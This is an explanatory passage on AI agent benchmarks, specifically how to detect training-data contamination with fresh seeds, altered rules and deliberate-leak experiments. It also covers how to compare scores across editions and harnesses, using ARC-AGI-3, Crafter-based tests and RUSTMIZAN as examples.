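The version of the code matters because even a small change can make the same seed produce a different map. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) released the generator, settings and five Crafter seeds they used in *EMemBench*, a test of how well agents remember their own play. Anyone could therefore rerun the test with new seeds, although five seeds would be too few to detect most leaks.

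Suppose a model plays 50 published seeds and 50 secret ones, once each. It averages 62 points on the published seeds and 55 on the secret ones, with a standard deviation of 20 in both sets. The standard error of the difference is

√(20²/50 + 20²/50) = 4 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference runs from roughly −1 to 15. There may have been a leak, or the published seeds may have been easier by chance. With 200 seeds in each set, the standard error would fall to 2 and the interval would run from 3 to 11, which would be good evidence of a leak. With only five in each, the difference would have to be at least 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. Playing the same five seeds many times wouldn't solve this, because some maps are harder than others.

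Testing an older model, trained before the seeds were published, can make the comparison more precise. Suppose it scores 48 on the published seeds and 46 on the secret ones, which suggests that the published set is slightly easier. The new model's scores are then 14 points higher than the older model's on the published seeds and 9 points higher on the secret ones, leaving a 5-point difference to explain. Comparing the two models seed by seed usually gives a smaller standard error, because both tend to score poorly on the same maps.

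Secret seeds may not stay secret once testers have used them, since the model's developer can often record the test inputs. But testers can pick new seeds with almost no effort, whereas replacing a set of hand-written secret games takes months of work.

If a game has altered rules, testers need to draw new rules as well as new maps, because an agent that remembers the old rules can apply them on any map. Ideally, testers would also try another generator.

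| What the testers change | What a lower score may show |
|---|---|
| The map, under published rules | The model had memorised maps or moves |
| The rules, using the same generator | It had memorised the rules of published worlds |
| The generator | It had learned habits that suit only the first generator |

If testers draw both the published and the new instances at random from one generator, the two sets are equally hard on average. If the new instances come from a second generator, a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder.

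### When the agent has practised on the generator

A developer with access to the generator can train an agent on a million seeds without needing the published ones. The agent might then score 90 on both the published and the secret seeds, and the fresh-seed test would show no sign of a leak.

The CoinRun agent that got a new level in every episode shows how this can happen. It had never seen the test levels, so a fresh-seed test would correctly show that it had memorised none of them. That result supports the claim that the agent can play CoinRun, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar platform game, because it had practised CoinRun for 256 million steps.

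Changing the generator can reveal this kind of preparation. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues describe earlier experiments with simple arcade games, in which agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generators had made their training levels. Designers can also keep part of a generator secret, as TCG-Bench does with its private cards, or ask a separate team to write a second generator. They can check whether the new worlds are harder by testing a reference player that hasn't practised on either generator.

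### Public and private games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones, which the organisers use to test companies' models over the internet. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unfamiliar games, lists scores on both sets for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3% | 0.8% |
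| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Sol's higher score on the public games is not clear evidence of memorisation, because Sol would probably have done better on those games even if it had never seen any of them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers deliberately made the public games easier, for both people and AI, and included many mechanics in the private games that don't appear in the public ones.

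The scoring formula corrects for only part of this difference. Scores are relative to human play, so they don't fall when a level takes both humans and agents longer. But an agent scores no points for a level it can't finish, and agents fail to finish levels more often in harder games.

The dates also make widespread memorisation unlikely. Sol's reported training data ends in February 2026, and the full public set came out in March. However, three of the public games were already available in 2025, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes. Those three could be enough to explain the difference, because a gap of 5.5 percentage points across 25 games is about 138 points, less than two perfect scores. Sol could have gained those points by remembering two of the three early games, or by doing well on a couple of easy ones.

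Outsiders could recalculate the public average without the three early games, because ARC Prize publishes the result of each public game. But it publishes only overall scores for the semi-private part of *ARC-AGI-3*, so outsiders can't calculate a standard error for the difference between the sets.

The harness can also affect scores much more than the choice of games does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning between moves and summarise long histories instead of losing the oldest parts. If testers had used different harnesses for the two sets, they could easily have mistaken the harness's effect for memorisation.

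OpenAI also estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The same estimate for the semi-private games would help show how much harder they are.

Comparing scores on public and semi-private games no longer works for the strongest models. In ARC Prize's test with preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's score on the semi-private games was almost perfect, so it could hardly have scored higher on the public games even if it had memorised them. That score also doesn't rule out practice on similar games.

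Such practice can carry over unevenly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which hired researchers built harnesses around three public games, which were then tested on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The paper concludes that success on the games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But neither of these two games was among the original three, so the preparation did help greatly with one unseen game. Faisal also reports that the creator of a prize-winning competition entry found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results.

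DiG-bench, a set of 70 text games with hidden rules, would allow a fairer comparison. *Schema* describes its seven levels of difficulty, each with three public games and seven private ones. Even so, for an agent that wins about 70% of games, the difference between the public and private win rates would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Memorisation would have to raise the public win rate by more than 20 points before testers could be reasonably sure of it.

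### Leaking the answers on purpose

Testers rarely know what was in a commercial model's training data. They can avoid this problem by deliberately training an open model on the test material and checking whether altering the test removes the resulting gain in score.

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with computer code. The benchmark contains 173 programs in the language Rust, based on 42 real security flaws. Models have to decide whether each program is unsafe, and name the functions and lines at fault. The researchers trained three small open models on the programs and their answers, going through the material ten times. They then tested the models on the originals and on three kinds of altered copy:

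- *Neutral* edits changed the layout, renamed variables and functions, or rewrote loops.
- *Misleading* edits added comments or names that gave false hints about safety.
- *Rust-specific* edits used features of the language, for example by wrapping a value and immediately unwrapping it.

The edits disguised the programs without changing their behaviour, so they were not rule changes. The table shows how well the models identified the faulty functions, scored from 0 to 100 with a penalty for false alarms. Each entry gives the score before and after the leak.

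| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading | Rust-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 / 50.0 | 6.0 / 18.2 | 6.7 / 20.3 | 1.3 / 43.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.7 / 71.6 | 13.2 / 67.4 | 8.4 / 61.4 | 15.5 / 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 3.5 / 82.1 | 2.5 / 61.4 | 0.9 / 50.0 | 4.5 / 82.0 |

To see how well an edit worked, one can calculate how much of the gain survived it:

surviving share = (gain from the leak on altered copies) / (gain from the leak on originals)

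The neutral edits left 75% of the gain for Qwen2.5 Coder, calculated as (61.4 − 2.5) / (82.1 − 3.5), 90% for Qwen3 and 25% for Llama. The Rust-specific edits had even less effect, leaving between 87% and 99% of the gain.

The researchers conclude that neutral and misleading edits counter contamination, based mainly on a task in which models had to name the faulty lines. The leak raised scores on that task by 47 to 72 points, and both kinds of edit removed most or all of the gain. Llama, for instance, scored 2.3 on the misleading copies before the leak and 1.1 after it.

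The difference probably arises because the edits changed some answers and not others. A new layout moves the faulty line, so a memorised line number is wrong. The faulty function is still in the program, and a model can recognise it by its contents even under a new name. The answer to whether the program is unsafe doesn't change. After the leak, Qwen2.5 Coder answered that question correctly for every original program and every misleading and Rust-specific copy.

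*RUSTMIZAN* also reports results for four commercial models that the researchers hadn't trained. Neutral edits lowered their average score for naming lines by only half a point, which gives no sign of an earlier leak. But the average can miss individual cases of memorisation. In one log, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled a flaw's official catalogue number and line numbers that weren't in the prompt.

A similar experiment with an altered survival game would need two copies of an open model. One would train on walkthroughs of several published worlds, and the other on the same amount of text, in the same format, about unrelated games. The second copy would serve as a control because a model can gain points just by learning how to write its answers, as may have happened in Alrashed and colleagues' card game.

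Both copies would then play the published worlds, new maps of those worlds, new rules from the same generator, and worlds from a different generator. If the first copy lost its advantage as soon as the rules changed, it had memorised particular worlds and the alteration had worked. If it lost the advantage only with the different generator, it had learned regularities of the original generator. If it did worse than the control under new rules, the walkthroughs were misleading it. Researchers could also vary how often the walkthroughs appeared in training, since ten passes over the exact answers is probably much heavier exposure than a few web pages.

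## How can scores be compared when the rules differ?

Suppose an agent scores 60 in a set of altered survival games in 2026, and a newer agent scores 70 in 2027. If both agents played the same games, the newer one may have trained on them. If the testers introduced new rules in between, the newer agent can't have memorised them, but the new games may be easier, or they may reward exploration where the old ones rewarded planning. Changing the rules therefore protects against memorisation but makes scores harder to compare over the years, because it changes what the test measures. Testers can ease this trade-off by keeping part of the test constant, though every way of doing so has a drawback.

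### Sticky actions in Atari games

Atari games had a mild form of this problem, because they were predictable enough for a program to replay a good sequence of moves without looking at the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) recommended sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A sequence that changes action 20 times then runs exactly as planned in only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of attempts. The Brute, a program that searches for good sequences and doesn't react to the screen, did far worse when the researchers tested it with sticky actions.

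Sticky actions also make a game harder for an agent that watches the screen, since a jump may come a moment late. Scores from before and after the change were therefore not comparable, so the researchers reran established learning methods to give later work a new baseline.

A dispute followed over Go-Explore, a method that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber announced in 2018 with record scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which earlier agents had rarely found any reward. Go-Explore saved promising moments of play, jumped back to them to explore further, and then trained a network to repeat the best sequences reliably. The first scores came from tests without sticky actions, and critics objected that rival methods had been tested with them. The team then tested with sticky actions too, but critics also objected to the training, because few rivals had been allowed to jump back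 to saved moments. The team argued that randomness mattered only in the final test. Scores from identical tests may therefore not be comparable if the agents trained under different conditions.

Sticky actions disrupt only memorised move sequences and leave every strategy valid, yet they still split the Atari results into two series. Changing what objects do is a larger change, so it will split results further.

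### Giving every agent the same worlds

The simplest way to compare scores is to have every agent play the same set of altered worlds, called a fixed panel. This makes comparisons much more precise, because a hard world then lowers every agent's score.

Suppose an agent's average score varies from world to world with a standard deviation of 15 points, and two agents each play seven worlds. If each agent gets its own random draw of worlds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

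√(15²/7 + 15²/7) ≈ 8.0 points.

If both play the same seven worlds, and their scores correlate at 0.8 across those worlds, it is

√(2 × 15² × (1 − 0.8)/7) ≈ 3.6 points.

With so few worlds, if each agent were tested on a separate draw, one would have to lead by more than 17 points before testers could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. If both were tested on the same worlds, a lead of about 9 points would be enough. Getting the same standard error from separate draws would take 35 worlds for each agent.

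A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for two similar agents but optimistic for very different ones. Across the seven published *Mars* worlds, the average rewards of ReAct and DreamerV3 correlate at only about 0.36. At that correlation, the standard error in the example would be 6.4 points, and testing both agents on the same worlds would help much less.

Developers can train on a fixed panel once it leaks. A panel of seven worlds is also small enough for one odd world to change the result.

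Testers who can run only a limited number of games also have to choose between more sets of rules, or templates, and more maps for each template. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points between templates and 10 points between maps of the same template. With 70 games, seven templates with ten maps each give an agent's average score a standard error of 5.8 points, while 70 templates with one map each reduce it to 2.2. If a generator can supply enough templates, one map per template is the better choice. But testers then can't tell whether a low score comes from a hard set of rules or an unlucky map, such as one where a herd of cows that shoot appears beside the player.

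### The same goals or the same reference player

When the worlds themselves have to change, testers can keep the same list of goals, as *Mars* does with Crafter's 22 achievements. However, the achievements may become easier or harder. Collecting a diamond is one of the hardest in the standard game, but in the world with rewritten recipes the player can pick one up by hand. Two agents that each unlock twelve achievements in different worlds may have done very different things, so testers should at least publish how often an agent unlocked each achievement.

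Another option is to measure difficulty with a reference player. Atari researchers often place an agent between random play and a human tester:

relative score = 100 × (agent − random) / (reference − random)

Suppose random play scores 5 points in both the standard game and an altered one. The reference player scores 45 in the standard game and 25 in the altered game, while the agent scores 25 and 15. In both games, the agent's score is halfway between random play and the reference player, so its relative score is 50%. This suggests that it lost points only because the altered game is harder. ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench also use relative scores. ARC-AGI-3 bases them on the number of moves people need, and Learn2Play Bench uses a reference score for each game.

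Relative scores become unstable when the reference player barely beats random play. If random play earns 5 points in one world, the reference player earns 7 and the agent earns 11, the agent's relative score is 300%, and that world can dominate the average. Testers can cap each score or report the median instead.

Researchers also have to decide what the reference player should know. People expect ladders and trees to work as usual, so an altered game slows them down too. Scoring an agent relative to people therefore cancels out some of the harm done by familiar expectations, while scoring it relative to a program that learned from scratch does not. An agent could look unaffected by a rule change on the first measure and badly affected on the second. People are the right reference for claims about human-level adaptation, but a program that learned from scratch is better for measuring the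 effect of memory.

Human reference scores are also hard to renew, because someone who has played a game is no longer a newcomer to it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with 458 participants for a benchmark of 135 games. A reference program can play any number of new worlds, but its weaknesses affect every score measured against it. In *Mars*, one of two worlds seemed to show more harmful memory when DreamerV3 was the reference, and the other did when PPO replaced it.

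### Private sets and new editions

Testers can delay memorisation by keeping a fixed set of tests private and replacing it on a schedule. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep any data from its semi-private tests, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Between versions, every model is tested on the same private games. However, outsiders can't inspect those games and have to trust the organisers' description of them.

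Each new version also starts a new scale. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to November 2026, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and no formula converts one of these scores into another. Keeping only ARC-AGI-1 wouldn't have solved the problem, because ten entries in the table share a score of 98.5% on it and so can't be ranked against each other. Faisal reports that a fourth version, due in early 2027, will be aimed at another skill, inventing new ideas.

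Even two task sets within one version can be hard to compare. ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs that the semi-private tasks have leaked. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, and ARC Prize has given opposite answers. The paper that introduced ARC-AGI-3 describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder and expects semi-private scores to be up to 15 percentage points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, which fits the paper better than the policy. Which set is harder may depend on the agent, in which case no single correction would work for every model.

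### Linking one edition to the next

Exam boards use one method, called test equating, to compare students who sat different versions of a test. They put some of the same questions in both versions and use the results to estimate which version is harder. A designer of altered games could do the same with a few shared worlds.

Suppose the 2026 and 2027 editions have 20 worlds each, five of them shared:

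| | Whole edition | Five shared worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent, 2026 edition | 50 | 48 |
| New agent, 2027 edition | 62 | 54 |

The new agent scored 12 points higher overall but only 6 points higher on the shared worlds. The old agent scored 2 points more on the whole 2026 edition than on the shared worlds. If the same holds for the new agent, which scored 54 on the shared worlds, it would have scored about 56 on the 2026 edition. Half of the apparent improvement would then come from easier worlds.

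Five shared worlds provide only a weak link, because the 6-point lead on them has a standard error of 4.2 points, assuming the same standard deviation and correlation as before. The shared worlds should also resemble the rest of the test. In the textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, Kolen and Brennan (2014) recommend that shared questions form a miniature version of the whole exam. For an altered game, this means including each kind of rule change in about the same proportion as in the full test.

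The shared worlds have to stay secret for longer than the others, and a leak would do more damage. If the new agent had memorised these five worlds and scored 64 on them instead of 54, the same calculation would have raised its estimated score on all twenty worlds, putting it at 66 on the 2026 edition.

A safer method is to run the old agent on the new edition. Companies withdraw their models, but testers can keep copies of open models and run them on every edition. Testing several such models would also show whether equating makes sense. If each scores about 6 points more on the new edition, subtracting 6 is a reasonable correction. If one scores 15 points more and another 5 points less, the editions reward different skills, and no correction for difficulty will make them equivalent. This could easily happen if the rules were stated in one edition and hidden in the next.

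### How much the harness can change a score

Two agents' scores on the same games, under the same rules, may still not be comparable if their harnesses differ. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled, to 38.3%, when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise its history. Without these two settings, Sol had to work out the game again at each move from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. The settings also cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

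The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, accepted general settings that any customer can use but rejected harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that companies using different settings might not be competing on equal terms, but considered this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. The comparison in the article's title is also uneven because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an official score from the semi-private ones.

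The same gap between sets affects NVIDIA's (2026) result for Claude Opus 5 in AVO, a coding agent with lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. Opus 5 with AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports about 30% for the same model in the official test. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and test conditions also differed. Another harness, VISTA, also completed every public level with Opus 5, but NVIDIA had borrowed some ideas from VISTA for its own setup.

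Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what has happened so far. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.35% on the public games, where the standard harness gave 13.3%. Part of the improvement comes from retries, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80, allowing more reasoning, and kept the better score. An agent that wins half its games at random would average 50% in single attempts and 75% under such a rule. The 98.98% reported for Anthropic's models also combines results from two models, since Claude Fable 5 replayed the games in which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80.

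ARC Prize made a much cleaner comparison by running one model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same semi-private games with two harnesses. One was the standard harness, and the other was a provider adapter, which uses the model provider's own features to preserve reasoning and compress long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
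| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. It also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from about $26,000 to $17,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the small differences among the scores with the adapter mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the scores with and without it.

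Adapters also raised scores in the December results. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from one, and Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. The harness may also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead in ARC Prize's table of results, at 100% to 97.7%. The table doesn't label the harness, but its scores are so far above the standard ones that they probably come from adapters.

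The same column of that table lists GPT-5.6's standard-harness score of 7.8%, so comparing it with GPT-6's 99.95% means comparing two harnesses as well as two models. TNW admits it made this mistake in its coverage. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Changing the harness can affect scores as much as changing the rules. In *Mars*, changing all three kinds of rule lowered the ReAct agent's score by 7 of the 22 available points, or 32% of the maximum, and changing only the task dependencies lowered it by 12% of the maximum. The models and games are too different for an exact comparison with Astra's 36 points, but a tester who changed the harness and the rules together could easily attribute the difference in scores to the wrong change.

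The harness can also change how much a new rule seems to lower an agent's score. An agent that loses the record of a discovery, as ReAct could in *Mars*, may fall back on the standard rule, which fails in the altered game but still works in the standard one. For example, an agent might score 70 in the standard game and 40 in the altered one with a harness that loses such records, but 75 and 65 with one that keeps them. The new rules would seem to lower its score by 30 points with the first harness and by 10 with the second. Testers who want to measure reliance on old rules should run both games with at least two harnesses.

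It is harder to find out which part of a harness matters. Frieder attributes the success of two competition systems to many complementary choices rather than any single component. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four agents that differ by one step at a time. The first describes the game in text, the second writes a program that models it, the third also simplifies that program on a schedule, and the fourth must reproduce every recorded observation exactly. The last step also fixes the program's interface, so it changes two things, but the design is still far more informative than comparing two unrelated harnesses.

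### What testers should report

A score from an altered game is hard to interpret without a record of the test conditions. The table lists what the record should contain and gives an example of the confusion each item can prevent.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full rules of each world | A diamond may need an iron pickaxe in one world and bare hands in another |
| The seeds, and how testers chose them | One map may put dangerous animals beside the player |
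| The exact version of the code | The same seed can give a different map after an update |
| The agent's instructions, including any stated rules or warnings | An agent that knows the true rules can score far higher than one that has to discover them |
| The harness, reasoning effort, limits and cost | GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 38.6% to 99.9% on the same games |
| The number of runs, and whether testers kept the best | Keeping the better of two attempts can turn 50% into 75% |
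| Reference scores on the same instances | A low score may only mean that the world is hard |

The record should also include the exact wording of the rules, since testers may correct it later, as GENSTRAT's designers did with 34 of their rulebooks. It should include reasoning effort too, which is easy to overlook. TNW notes that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.99%. The first figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the second is close to its result at high effort, so the change may reflect only a different effort setting.

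Testers can't publish secret rules and seeds while they are still using them, but they can publish a cryptographic hash of the full list, a short code that doesn't reveal what is on it. When they retire the test, they release the list, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the testers didn't swap any worlds after seeing the scores.
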